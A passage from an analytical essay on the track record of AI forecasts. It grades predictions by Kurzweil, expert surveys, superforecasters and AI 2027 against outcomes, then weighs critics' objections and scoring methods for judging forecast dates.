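| Kurzweil | 2009 | 147 | 86% | 2% |
| Nine volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 46% |
| Second group of volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 30% | 57% |
| 34 volunteers | 2019 | 105 | 24% | 67% |

The programmer Dan Luu, in *futurist predictions*, gave Kurzweil's predictions the lowest score in circulation, 7 percent. He graded a Wikipedia list drawn from several of Kurzweil's works, so his score and the 86 percent cover different sets of predictions.

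Kurzweil's and the volunteers' assessments differ mostly because he read his predictions more generously. He had predicted that people would commonly have personal computers embedded in their clothing and jewelry, and he marked this correct because people carried music players in their pockets or clipped them to their sleeves. He also cited a jacket with 18 pockets for gadgets. He marked "most portable computers do not have keyboards" correct by counting cameras and music players as computers. He suggested counting each processor core separately to assess his prediction that people would typically have at least a dozen computers on and around their bodies.

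Kurzweil also allows his predictions a few years' leeway. He had expected a supercomputer of a certain speed by 2009, and when IBM scheduled one for 2012 he called the prediction essentially correct. He has a $20,000 bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. He says that if one passes in 2033, he will have lost the bet but his vision of the future will still have been essentially correct, because his critics think he is wrong by decades or centuries. That is a fair reply to someone who thinks it will never happen, but it doesn't help readers judge how far to trust the year.

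The score also depends on how the grader divides the text into predictions. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first statement false and the second true, which gives a score of 50 percent even though the only surprising prediction was wrong. Many other predictions are versions of a single claim about cheaper computing, so they tend to succeed or fail together.

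A score of 30 or 42 percent isn't bad for specific claims made ten years ahead, and Armstrong considered Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster who is very poor at judging his own record. But Kurzweil's errors tend to put dates too early. In 2001, for example, he predicted that within ten years life expectancy would be rising by more than a year every year. He said it was already rising by "almost a half a year" per year, while Luu puts the real figure at about 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. Overstating the current rate and then assuming it will accelerate makes almost any forecast date too early.

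The scores for Ray Kurzweil's 2019 predictions give little reason to change his date for human-level AI, which he predicted in 1999 for 2029. Some readers of the scores suggested that his predictions come true about ten years late, which would move the date to 2039. Others suggested that everything takes twice as long as he expects, which would move it to 2059. But several of his worst misses were about virtual reality, such as phone calls with three-dimensional images projected into the eye, and those errors don't show that he is wrong about AI. His date of 2029 looks far more reasonable today than it did when he chose it.

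### Milestones that researchers dated

The researchers who answered AI Impacts' surveys also forecast dates for some narrower achievements, many of which have since happened. Alexander graded the 32 milestones from the 2016 survey in *Through a Glass Darkly*, a June 2023 review. By his count, AI had reached six sooner than the median forecast, and six were late or overdue. The researchers had expected AI to write a good high-school history essay in 2023, which was exactly right. Only one forecast missed badly. The researchers had been 90 percent sure that AI would have beaten the best human players of the video game Angry Birds by then.

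The 2022 survey repeated the questions word for word, and its forecasts were far less accurate. Nine milestones came sooner than expected and none came on time or late. The researchers had given eight of the nine less than a 10 percent chance of happening so early. Some milestones had already been reached before the survey. An AI beat top poker players in 2019, for example, but the median respondent in 2022 expected this in 2027. ChatGPT, released three months after the survey closed, reached five milestones that respondents had thought would take between four and ten years.

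Alexander suspects that the respondents were no better at forecasting in 2016 than in 2022. If people say "six years" about any task that sounds hard but possible, their forecast is 2022 when asked in 2016 and 2028 when asked in 2022. If AI then does the task in 2023, the first forecast is off by one year and the second by five, although both came from the same rule. The answers partly fit this explanation. The median milestone moved three years later between the two surveys, half the shift this rule would produce. The order in which the researchers expected AI to reach the milestones also had a correlation of only about 0.1 to 0.2 with the actual order.

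More of the 2016 forecasts can be graded now, and researchers seem to have expected AI to manage difficult reasoning too late and housework too early. The respondents expected AI to prove theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals in 2066, which was about forty years too late. They expected robots to fold laundry as well as the best humans by the middle of 2021, yet in November 2026 Erdil was still predicting that robots would do laundry at about human speed the following year.

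People who forecast regularly do better, though AI is harder for them than other subjects. Alexander cites an analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, 56 of them about AI. The site's forecasts beat a simple formula based on how often something has happened before, by 1.25 points on all questions and 0.88 points on the AI questions.

### Tests and mathematics

Benchmarks, standard sets of test problems for AI, make forecasts easy to grade because the result is a number. In 2021 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt had professional forecasters predict scores on two benchmarks, including MATH, a set of competition problems. They predicted that the best model would score 12.7 percent on MATH by June 2022, and many thought anything above 20 percent extremely unlikely (*The AI Risk Spectrum*, 2025). The real score was far outside the range they had thought plausible, and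 by the following year's contest it had reached 69.6 percent.

Two sources agree that participants in these contests underestimated progress, but they disagree about who did worst. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that the superforecasters underestimated it by the widest margin and still predicted too slow a pace in the second year, when machine-learning researchers had improved. *The AI Risk Spectrum* reports that experts underestimated progress even more than the forecasters did.

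The same thing happened in a larger exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. In it, 169 superforecasters and subject experts made forecasts about threats to humanity and tried to change each other's minds. One question was whether AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students, by 2025. The superforecasters gave this a 2.3 percent chance and the experts 8.6 percent, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* At the 2025 olympiad, a Google DeepMind model scored 35 out of 42, enough for gold.

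The experts were more open to the olympiad result, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate overall. It compared them on the 38 questions settled by mid-2025, which also covered subjects such as climate and disease.

Even after several years of surprises, most forecasts in 2025 still underestimated how fast AI would improve. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasts and sits on the LEAP panel, compared predictions with results in October 2026 (*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). In August 2025, he had forecast that AI would score 32 percent by the end of 2026 and 97 percent in 2030 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems with known answers. Most of the panel was less optimistic. AI reached 40 percent by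 the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, he forecast 23 percent by the end of 2026, well above the panel's average, but AI had already scored 53 percent by the end of 2025.

Todd gives two reasons for his own errors. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and he forecast a pace halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread low scores. On a curve that starts exponentially, going from 2 to 4 percent is a doubling, and two more doublings lead to 16 percent, while someone who adds two points each time expects only 8.

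Scoring forecasts before their deadline is biased toward finding ones that were too slow. A prediction for the end of 2026 can be proved too low in September, if the result has already passed it, but it can't be proved too high until the year is over. This bias can't explain a score of 94 percent when an optimist had expected 32, but it is a reason to be careful with smaller misses.

Forecasts about unsolved mathematics were the furthest off. In December 2024, AI Impacts asked researchers when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. According to Todd, the median answer was about 2054. AI solved one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem on the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, and proved another, the Riemann hypothesis, in November. Todd had given AI only a 7 percent chance of such a result by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the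 former head of Google, was among the few who predicted one, and Marcus called his July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

Armstrong and Sotala used the Riemann hypothesis to show why some progress is hard to date. They argued that steady work by many engineers is fairly predictable, but that nobody can say when an insight will come. They added that the hypothesis was so old that it probably wasn't about to be solved. They were right that insights are hard to date, which means a breakthrough can come much sooner than anyone expects.

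### Forecasts that were too early

People who run AI companies have often made the opposite error, expecting advances too soon. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that grades well-known public predictions, had graded five by September 2026 and marked four as misses. Three of the misses were predictions for 2025: Amodei expected AI to write 90 percent of code, Altman expected AI agents to join the workforce, and Musk expected AI smarter than any human. The only correct prediction was of the olympiad gold medal. The site credits it to Yudkowsky, who had a bet about it with Christiano.

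Five forecasts are too few to calculate a success rate, and a site that looks for the "loudest" predictions will collect more than its share of bad ones. Todd also finds that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. He thinks anyone who expected their six-month promises to take between six and 18 months would have done pretty well. He bases this rule on about 18 months of fast progress and doesn't claim that it works for promises about the next decade.

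*AI 2027* is the most detailed of the fast forecasts, and its authors have graded it themselves. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compares how fast each measure moved with the pace predicted in the scenario. A score of 1 means the measure moved at the predicted pace, and 0.5 means it moved half as fast. The combined score was about 0.65 in February 2026, and later data raised it to about 0.75 by July.

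Progress relative to the scenario differed a lot between measures. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether AI can fix real software faults, the scenario had the best score rising from 72 to 85 percent by the middle of 2025, but the actual best was only 74.5 percent. OpenAI's valuation also rose more slowly than in the scenario, while its revenue grew slightly faster. METR's time horizons, measured at 80 percent success, grew at 1.04 times the pace implied by the authors' model but only 0.66 times the pace on their published graph. The two figures differ because the graph contained an error. Giving each prediction equal weight, instead of each category, also raised the February figure to 0.75 with a mean and 0.84 with a median.

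A pace can be turned back into a date:

new date = start of scenario + (time allowed in scenario ÷ pace)

In the scenario, AI goes from automating all programming to superintelligence during 2027, about 21 to 33 months after publication. At 0.65 times the scenario's pace, this transition would take place 32 to 51 months after publication, from late 2027 to the middle of 2029. At 0.75 times the pace, it would run from about August 2027 to the end of 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo wrote in February that they expected slower growth in computing power and staff, which would delay the transition by perhaps another year.

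The calculation assumes that the first months of the scenario are a good guide to the rest, but the later months depend on AI speeding up AI research, and hardly any of that had happened by 2025. Still, the scenario has held up well considering that it was faster than its authors' own median forecasts. Todd ranks it among the most accurate forecasts of the period. Even its revenue figures turned out to be too low. It had the largest AI company earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning at a rate of about $65 billion.

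Ordinary forecasters have also occasionally expected faster progress than occurred. Respondents to a survey about AI in 2025 expected the top score on SWE-bench Verified to reach 88 percent by the end of the year, but the best model scored 81 percent.

### Jobs and growth

Forecasts of AI's effects on the economy have not been too slow in the same way. Most forecasters expected no large effect on employment or economic output by late 2026, and Todd notes that there hasn't been one. But they underestimated how much people would use and pay for AI. Most expected AI to assist with 4 percent of work tasks by the end of 2025, and it assisted with 5.7 percent. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

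Some of the forecasters who were right about jobs may have been right by accident. They correctly expected modest effects, but they also expected AI's abilities to be modest, and those turned out to be great. If someone had told them in 2025 that AI would solve a Millennium problem the next year, many would probably have predicted more disruption than there has been.

Hinton made the opposite mistake in 2016, when he said that deep learning would be better than radiologists within five years and that people should stop training radiologists. But the number of radiologists in the United States rose 17 percent between 2014 and 2023, from 30,723 to 36,024. AI Forecast Ledger marks his forecast as a miss for this reason, but the count tests only his conclusion about the profession. Hospitals could still be short of radiologists even if AI read scans better than people do, because radiologists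 have other duties and demand for scans can grow.

If AI keeps gaining abilities earlier than forecast but is slow to change how people work, HLMI may arrive before the date the surveys give, without most people noticing a change in their jobs any sooner than expected.

### From milestones to a date for superintelligence

AI researchers have misjudged a milestone before. According to a history of the field quoted by Open Philanthropy, some of the first researchers believed that a program that could play great chess would have reached the core of human intelligence. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, roughly when Kurzweil had predicted, but it could do nothing else. Today's models are far more general, so success in mathematics probably means more than success in chess did, but nobody knows how much more.

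The answers from December 2024 show how hard it is to apply the error on one question to another. The researchers put HLMI at 2042, and their date for the Millennium problem was about 28 years too late. Subtracting 28 years from 2042 gives 2014, ten years before they answered. A proportional correction seems fairer. The problem took about one-seventeenth of the time they expected, and one-seventeenth of the 18 years to HLMI is about one year. That gives a date around the beginning of 2026, but HLMI didn't arrive then.

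In 2023, Alexander warned against any such correction. He wrote that both sides assume the forecasters share the other side's bias, and that the forecasters have usually thought about their biases already. He was right that a reader's quick adjustment is unlikely to beat hundreds of considered answers. Since then, however, most errors in the forecasts for mathematics and programming have been dates that were too late, which is a reason to expect human-level AI somewhat sooner than the older surveys suggest. There is much less reason to change the estimated gap between human-level AI and superintelligence, because no settled milestone has tested it.

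People who forecast well on short-range questions may not be the ones to trust on long-range ones. As its tournament's questions for 2030 are settled, the Forecasting Research Institute plans to look into this by checking whether the people who forecast best over five to eight years hold different views about the more distant future.

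## Why critics say the dates cannot be checked

Critics of superintelligence forecasts have deeper objections than the long wait to find out whether the dates are right. Some say superintelligence is too vaguely defined for anyone to recognize when it arrives. Others say nobody has the skill to predict the date, and still others say a forecaster who misses can just pick a later year. Each objection applies much more to some dates than to others.

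### Four tests for a forecast

Nobody can wait until 2045 to decide how far to trust a forecast for 2045. Vetting a forecast means judging it before anyone knows the outcome, and four questions do most of the work:

1. Is the event defined? A forecast needs resolution criteria, a written rule for deciding whether it came true. Two people who disagree about AI should be able to apply the rule and get the same answer.
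2. Is the reasoning shown? Readers should be able to see which facts and guesses produce the date, and to change them.
3. Does the forecaster have a relevant record? Success on similar questions over similar periods counts for most.
4. Would anything observable before the date count against it? A forecaster who says what should have happened by 2030 gives readers a way to find out early that 2045 is in trouble.

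In *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* (MIT Technology Review, 2017), the roboticist Rodney Brooks, a former head of MIT's AI laboratory, describes a forecast of his own that could be checked. The storage on a $400 iPod grew from 10 gigabytes in 2002 to 160 in 2007, and he used to extend the trend to impress sponsors. The trend implied 160,000 gigabytes by 2017, when the best iPhone had 256. Growth had stopped once the device could hold any reasonable person's music collection. The forecast was badly wrong, but anyone could have seen it failing within a few years.

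### Thresholds that nobody may notice

Some researchers argue that AGI isn't a coherent threshold. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, the RAND Corporation's April 2026 review of methods, treats this as a serious objection. A system may program like an expert and fail at elementary physical reasoning, and nobody agrees on how to combine such results. A system that beats people in 80 percent of fields could be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on the other 20 percent. According to the review, "all tasks at expert level" remains a clear standard however uneven the progress. That is true, but people also want to know how far away AGI is, and the standard can only be used to judge whether it has been reached.

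Other definitions depend on things that nobody can observe. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), an automated coder exists once an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. No company faces that choice, so no public event will mark the day its preference changes. The surveys' date for HLMI has a similar problem because it is the date when HLMI becomes feasible. If laboratories could build such machines in 2042 but chose not to, people could argue indefinitely about whether the forecast had come true.

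### No past cases to count

An insurer can estimate how many houses will burn down next year from the share that burned down in earlier years. Statisticians call that share a base rate. Superintelligence has never arrived, so forecasters have no base rate for it.

The obvious substitute is to count the failures so far. A rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace does this for an event that has not happened in *n* trials:

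chance that it happens in the next *k* trials = k ÷ (n + k + 1)

AI has been a named field since 1956. If each year counts as a trial, there have been 70 trials without human-level AI, and the chance reaches 50 percent after another 71, in 2097. But a trial could just as well be a fixed amount of research. If the total amount of AI research ever done doubles every five years, the next five years will contain as many trials as all of history so far, and the chance reaches 50 percent around 2031. The two dates are 66 years apart, and the record of failure can't show which way of counting is right.

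Critics are therefore correct that history doesn't supply a date, but that doesn't mean people can say nothing useful. In *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, Davila Montenegro (2026) criticizes forecasters who predict a year for human extinction, but accepts that researchers can study mechanisms, test components and collect expert judgments. He asks forecasters to state their assumptions and explain which observations would change the forecast, which amounts to the second and fourth tests.

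### Whether AI experts can have the skill

Building AI and predicting its progress are different skills. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, examines when a professional's intuition deserves trust. Kahneman had spent much of his career showing that intuition fails, while Klein had studied firefighters and others whose intuition works. They expected to disagree but agreed on two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to provide valid cues, and the person must have had enough practice and good feedback to learn them.

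Nurses who care for newborns can meet both conditions. Some recognize a dangerous infection before the blood test comes back positive, because the early signs are real and they have seen many sick babies. Stock traders fail the first condition, because a price already reflects any public information that would help to predict it. Kahneman and Klein put long-range political forecasting in the same group as stock picking. They cite Philip Tetlock's long study, in which highly educated experts predicted distant political events no better than untrained newspaper readers, and conclude that the task is "simply impossible". They point out that the twentieth century would have been very different, in ways nobody can specify, if Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been born female.

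AI researchers get plenty of feedback on whether a training method works, but little on their forecasts of human-level AI. Someone who always looks twenty years ahead might get feedback twice in a career, and so far it could only have been "not yet". Kahneman and Klein use the term "fractionated expertise" for skill at some of a profession's tasks but not others, as with weather forecasters, who predict temperature better than hail. They also found that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. In a later METR trial of early-2025 AI tools, cited in the RAND review, experienced programmers worked 19 percent slower with the tools but believed they had worked 20 percent faster. People who can misjudge their own output this badly may also misjudge AI's progress.

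Some forecasters publish calculations rather than hunches, so this argument may not apply to them. Kahneman and Klein suggest that writing a judgment down as a formula helps. In 1970 Goldberg had 29 clinicians diagnose patients from personality tests, then built a formula for each clinician that imitated how they weighed the scores. The formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians because they applied the same weights every time. A model built from a forecaster's guesses could therefore be more accurate than the forecaster. But the personality tests contained information about the patients, and consistency doesn't help if the guesses have nothing to do with when superintelligence will arrive.

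"Impossible" is probably too strong a word for forecasting AI. Computing power and spending have followed fairly regular trends, so the next few years of AI may be predictable, unlike the next few decades of politics. It is also unclear who should replace AI researchers as forecasters. Superforecasters know more about forecasting but less about AI, and the RAND review found no empirical basis for deciding which expertise should count for more.

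### Faith, magic and missing evidence

The harshest form of this criticism comes from philosophy. In *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic* (2011), Selmer and Alexander Bringsjord, later joined by Paul Bello, argue that people who believe in the singularity are fideists, meaning that they believe on faith. They apply a framework for beliefs about momentous, unseen things, such as miracles, and find neither a rationalist argument for the singularity, which would deduce the conclusion from certain premises, nor an empiricist one, which would support it with observations.

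Among other things, the Bringsjords and Bello dispute Chalmers's premise that human-level AI will come eventually unless something prevents it. They argue that human minds might compute things no ordinary computer can, and that no one can prove otherwise. If they do, AI built on ordinary computers would never match them, so the premise isn't certain. The Bringsjords and Bello conclude that believers in the singularity lack good grounds for expecting it, not that it won't happen.

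Certainty is the wrong standard for a forecast. Nobody can deduce from certain premises whether it will rain tomorrow either, and a person who gives superintelligence a 50 percent chance by some year is admitting doubt. Vinge replied similarly that pure rationalism isn't much use outside mathematics, and that planners should consider several scenarios and watch for signs of each.

The complaint about missing observations was much stronger, at least in 2011. But the critics also proposed a milestone, a machine that writes a program when given a simple function in standard mathematical notation. Language models now do this routinely, so some of the evidence the critics asked for now exists, although it concerns human-level programming and not superintelligence. The critics had also searched enthusiasts' writings for an account of how superhuman intelligence would differ from human intelligence,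 and found none. Vinge suggested that, at a minimum, it would be a machine that passes the Turing test and thinks much faster than a person. Most forecasters mean more than speed, but few have said how they would measure the other differences.

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues more narrowly that the hypothesis depends on insufficiently supported assumptions about growth. This objection is more useful than an accusation of faith because researchers could test it with data, for example by trying to measure how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

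Brooks makes a similar charge by imagining Isaac Newton with an iPhone. Newton could not have explained it, so he would not have known its limits. He might have thought it would run forever without recharging, or wondered whether it could turn lead into gold. Brooks argues that people talk about AGI in the same way. Because nobody knows its limits, he says, nobody can refute any claim about its powers, and he calls such claims faith-based. This is a fair warning about forecasts that rely on superintelligence to remove every obstacle. It applies less to a forecast about AI research next year, because the forecaster can study existing systems.

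### Performance mistaken for competence

Brooks (2015) also thinks that forecasters misread demonstrations. In *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise*, he points out that chess programs beat every human player but could not explain why one kind of move is better than another, or teach anyone the game except by playing it. When a person does something well, we can assume a lot about what else they can do. He argues that people make the same assumption about machines and so expect general AI too soon.

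Brooks's best known example, from a 2017 article in MIT Technology Review, is a program that labels a photograph "people playing Frisbee in a park". A person who could do that would also know roughly how far people can throw a Frisbee and whether anyone can eat one. Brooks wrote that such programs had "no chance" of answering those questions. He was right about the programs of the time, but current models can do both.

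Brooks's distinction between doing a task and having the wider ability it would imply in a person still matters, although AI now falls short in different places. The RAND review reports that when researchers hid one of the answer options in MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge in 57 subjects, GPT-4 guessed the missing text 57 percent of the time. The model may have seen the questions in training, in which case its score overstated what it knew. Brooks's objection is one of the more helpful ones because it suggests a test. A reader can take a skill that AI has shown, list what else a person with that skill could do, and check whether the AI can do those things too. A date based on benchmark scores deserves more trust if the AI passes this test.

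### Moving dates and saying "not soon"

A forecaster whose date passes can name a later one. Revising a forecast is reasonable when the evidence changes. In April 2026, for example, Kokotajlo moved his median for an automated coder earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. But the old forecast should stay on the record with its probability attached. A well-calibrated forecaster's median dates should pass without the event half the time, so one miss proves little. Five misses in a row on unrelated questions would happen to such a forecaster only about 3 percent of the time.

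Careless reporting can make a forecast date seem to move when it hasn't. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), the AI Futures Project complains that The Guardian, The Washington Post and other newspapers compared the most likely year in its old forecast with the median in its new one. When a forecast has a long tail of late dates, the most likely year comes before the median, so this comparison shows a delay even if the forecast hasn't changed.

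People who doubt the early dates are making forecasts too, though they seldom write them down. Brooks, an exception, published a list of dated predictions on January 1, 2018 and promised to review them every year until 2050. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026), he judges that they have held up pretty well and were, if anything, a little too optimistic. *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, from the summer of 2026, lists the predictions that remain. He expects no robot before 2048 that seems "as intelligent, as attentive, and as faithful, as a dog", and none before 2050 that understands its own existence, or understands the existence of humans the way a six-year-old does.

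These are clearer than most skeptics' forecasts, but they have some familiar defects. It is unclear who would decide whether a robot seems as faithful as a dog. A forecast of "no earlier than 2048" is wrong only if the event happens before 2048, so it counts as correct even if the event never happens. Brooks now thinks his two remaining dates for people on Mars were wildly optimistic, yet he expects to mark both as "not wrong" when those years arrive.

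A skeptic can also redefine the predicted event instead of changing its date. Brooks uses the label "hemming and hawing" for achievements that look like what he said would take longer but differ from what people had promised. He applies it to driverless taxis because remote staff help the cars when they get stuck. That seems reasonable, and he also relaxed a definition to his own disadvantage by counting such taxis towards his prediction about fifty US cities. He was more generous to himself in counting large language models as the "next big thing" beyond deep learning, which he had predicted would emerge between 2023 and 2027. Language models are a form of deep learning, so a stricter grader might have called that prediction wrong.

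People who say superintelligence is at least fifty years away have no base rate to rely on, and they get no better feedback on their forecasts than people who expect it in five years. They may well be right, but their claim needs the same scrutiny.

### Scoring rules, agreement and bets

Forecasters have a standard way of grading probabilities, the Brier score:

Brier score = (stated probability − outcome)²

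The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70 percent chance that AI will pass some test this year. She scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it passes and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it fails. If 70 percent is what she really believes, she expects an average of:

0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21

If she exaggerates and says 90 percent, the two possible scores are 0.01 and 0.81, and her expected score rises to 0.25. Any other departure from her real opinion also makes it worse. A scoring rule with this property is called proper because it gives forecasters a reason to be honest.

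A single forecast's score is weak evidence of skill, because a reckless forecaster can get lucky. Measuring skill requires averaging scores over many questions, but the first arrival of superintelligence can provide only one. Forecasters can be scored on earlier milestones, but skill at predicting those may not carry over to predicting the final date.

Scoring forecasts year by year also favors whoever says "not soon" until superintelligence arrives, whether or not their doubts were justified. Suppose one person gives it a 10 percent chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and another gives it 1 percent. If it doesn't arrive, they score 0.01 and 0.0001, where lower is better, so the second person comes out slightly ahead. If it does, they score 0.81 and about 0.98, and the second person is well behind.

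When a question won't be settled for decades, survey organizers might be tempted to reward forecasters for agreeing with one another, since they can measure agreement today. Suppose a panel's average forecast for an event is 60 percent, but the evidence supports only 20 percent. If that average replaces the outcome in the scoring formula, a member who says 60 percent gets a perfect score of zero, while one who follows the evidence and says 20 percent gets a worse score of 0.16. Kahneman and Klein note that researchers often rely on colleagues' opinions to identify the best fire captains. This works because the colleagues have seen how the fires turned out. Panel members have no such outcomes by which to judge one another's forecasts of superintelligence.

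Agreement between methods can mislead in the same way. In its mid-2026 update, the AI Futures Project forecast the automated coder from three starting points: time horizons, coding uplift and AI companies' revenue. All three gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. But the methods are less independent than they look, because the forecasters chose many of the inputs by judgment. They say they tried not to look at the results before choosing them, but acknowledge that they may have leaned unconsciously towards their existing views. They also acknowledge that Lifland had seen the output of a simplified model before he set his figures for uplift.

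Bets avoid some of these problems because both sides have to agree on terms and the loser has to pay. Kurzweil's bet with Kapor makes his date for the Turing test much easier to check than his date for the singularity. Bets on superintelligence itself are harder to arrange because they could tie up the money for decades, and someone who bets on a catastrophe may not survive to collect.

### What the 2026 review found missing

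The RAND review lists four things that AGI forecasting lacks: resolved forecasts to calibrate against, benchmarks that don't quickly become too easy or open to gaming, continuous tracking of what the newest AI systems can do, and independent checks of the influential forecasting models. A single person or team usually builds an AGI forecasting model, and hardly anyone tries to reproduce the results, whereas competing groups have refined weather models for decades.

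Even the measurements can come from companies with a stake in the results. OpenAI paid for the FrontierMath benchmark and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who contributed problems had not been told about this, and the arrangement became public only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's results on the benchmark.

The review rates how robust different signals are. It gives "high" to growth in computing power, investment, and the general movement of forecasts towards earlier dates. It gives "medium" to the continuation of scaling laws (the regular improvement of models with more data and computing power) and "low" to predictions of a specific year. The "high" for the movement of forecasts may be generous, because the rating is supposed to reflect how consistent and independent the evidence is, and the review warns that forecasters share social networks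 and incentives, so their errors may be correlated.

Some of the gaps are also smaller than the review suggests. It says no forecasts have been resolved because AGI hasn't arrived, but a forecast of AGI by 2000 was resolved when 2000 ended without it. Titotal's critique of the *AI 2027* model was an independent check that found errors. The review also repeats Armstrong and Sotala's mistaken finding about experts and non-experts. Language models drafted most of the review and its authors then checked the citations, but that won't catch an error in a cited paper.

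The low rating for specific years supports Davila Montenegro's point that a precise year "cannot supply precision missing from the underlying evidence". Forecasters can reply that a median was never meant to be precise and that they also publish a range. But Kokotajlo's range of 2027 to 2195 for superintelligence, though it may honestly reflect his uncertainty, is almost impossible to prove wrong. A forecast that is vague about the distant date can still be tested if it makes precise predictions for the next year or two.

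### Four dates put to the tests

The table applies the four tests to dates from futurist books, surveys and models.

| Forecast | Event defined? | Reasoning shown? | Relevant record? | Testable before the date? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil: singularity by 2045 | Poorly; nobody knows how to measure a millionfold gain in intelligence | Yes, for hardware; the threshold is his own choice | Long and public, but graders disagree about it | Partly, through computing prices and his 2029 date for the Turing test |
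| 2012–2013 survey: HLMI by 2040, superintelligence within 30 years | Loosely; "most professions" is ambiguous | No | None collected | Hardly |
| 2024 survey: HLMI by 2042 | Strictly, but for feasibility, which may be hard to observe | No | Mixed, from milestones in earlier surveys | Partly, through the milestones in the same survey |
| AI Futures Project: superhuman AI researcher in 2027 | Fairly well | Yes, though key inputs are guesses | Short; *AI 2027* was somewhat too fast | Yes, through AI's measured effect on research |

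The 2012–2013 survey shows how hard it is to test a date given without milestones. Its respondents' median estimate of the year by which HLMI had a 10 percent chance of arriving was 2022, and that year passed without HLMI. They had implied a 90 percent chance of that outcome, so it is only weak evidence against their forecast. The 2024 survey did include milestones, and AI solved a Millennium Prize problem decades ahead of the median forecast. But none of the respondents had said how such a surprise should change the date for HLMI, so readers have to judge whether 2042 is now too late an estimate.

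Most of these dates can be checked once they arrive. In 2042, for example, testing machines against workers in one occupation after another could show whether machines do every task better and more cheaply than people. The AI Futures Project's forecast can be checked within 13 months. The parts of Kurzweil's 2045 forecast about computing prices are also easy to check, but no measurement could settle whether people had become a million times more intelligent unless he first says what to measure.

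A checkable date can also become uncheckable, as the AI Futures Project's would if governments or companies deliberately slowed AI development. The forecast could contribute to that slowdown by frightening people into acting, or it could attract investment that helps make it come true. Gordon Moore said that his law about computer chips had become "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy" because companies feared falling behind it. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century doctor who accurately predicted which patients would develop typhoid because he infected them himself, by examining their tongues without washing his hands.

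Even when a forecast is well defined, a single outcome cannot show whether its probability was right. If HLMI arrives in 2041, that will be consistent with both a 50 percent and an 80 percent chance of arrival by 2042. A forecaster who said 80 percent will get a better Brier score than one who said 50 percent, but only their other forecasts can show whether the extra confidence was skill or luck.
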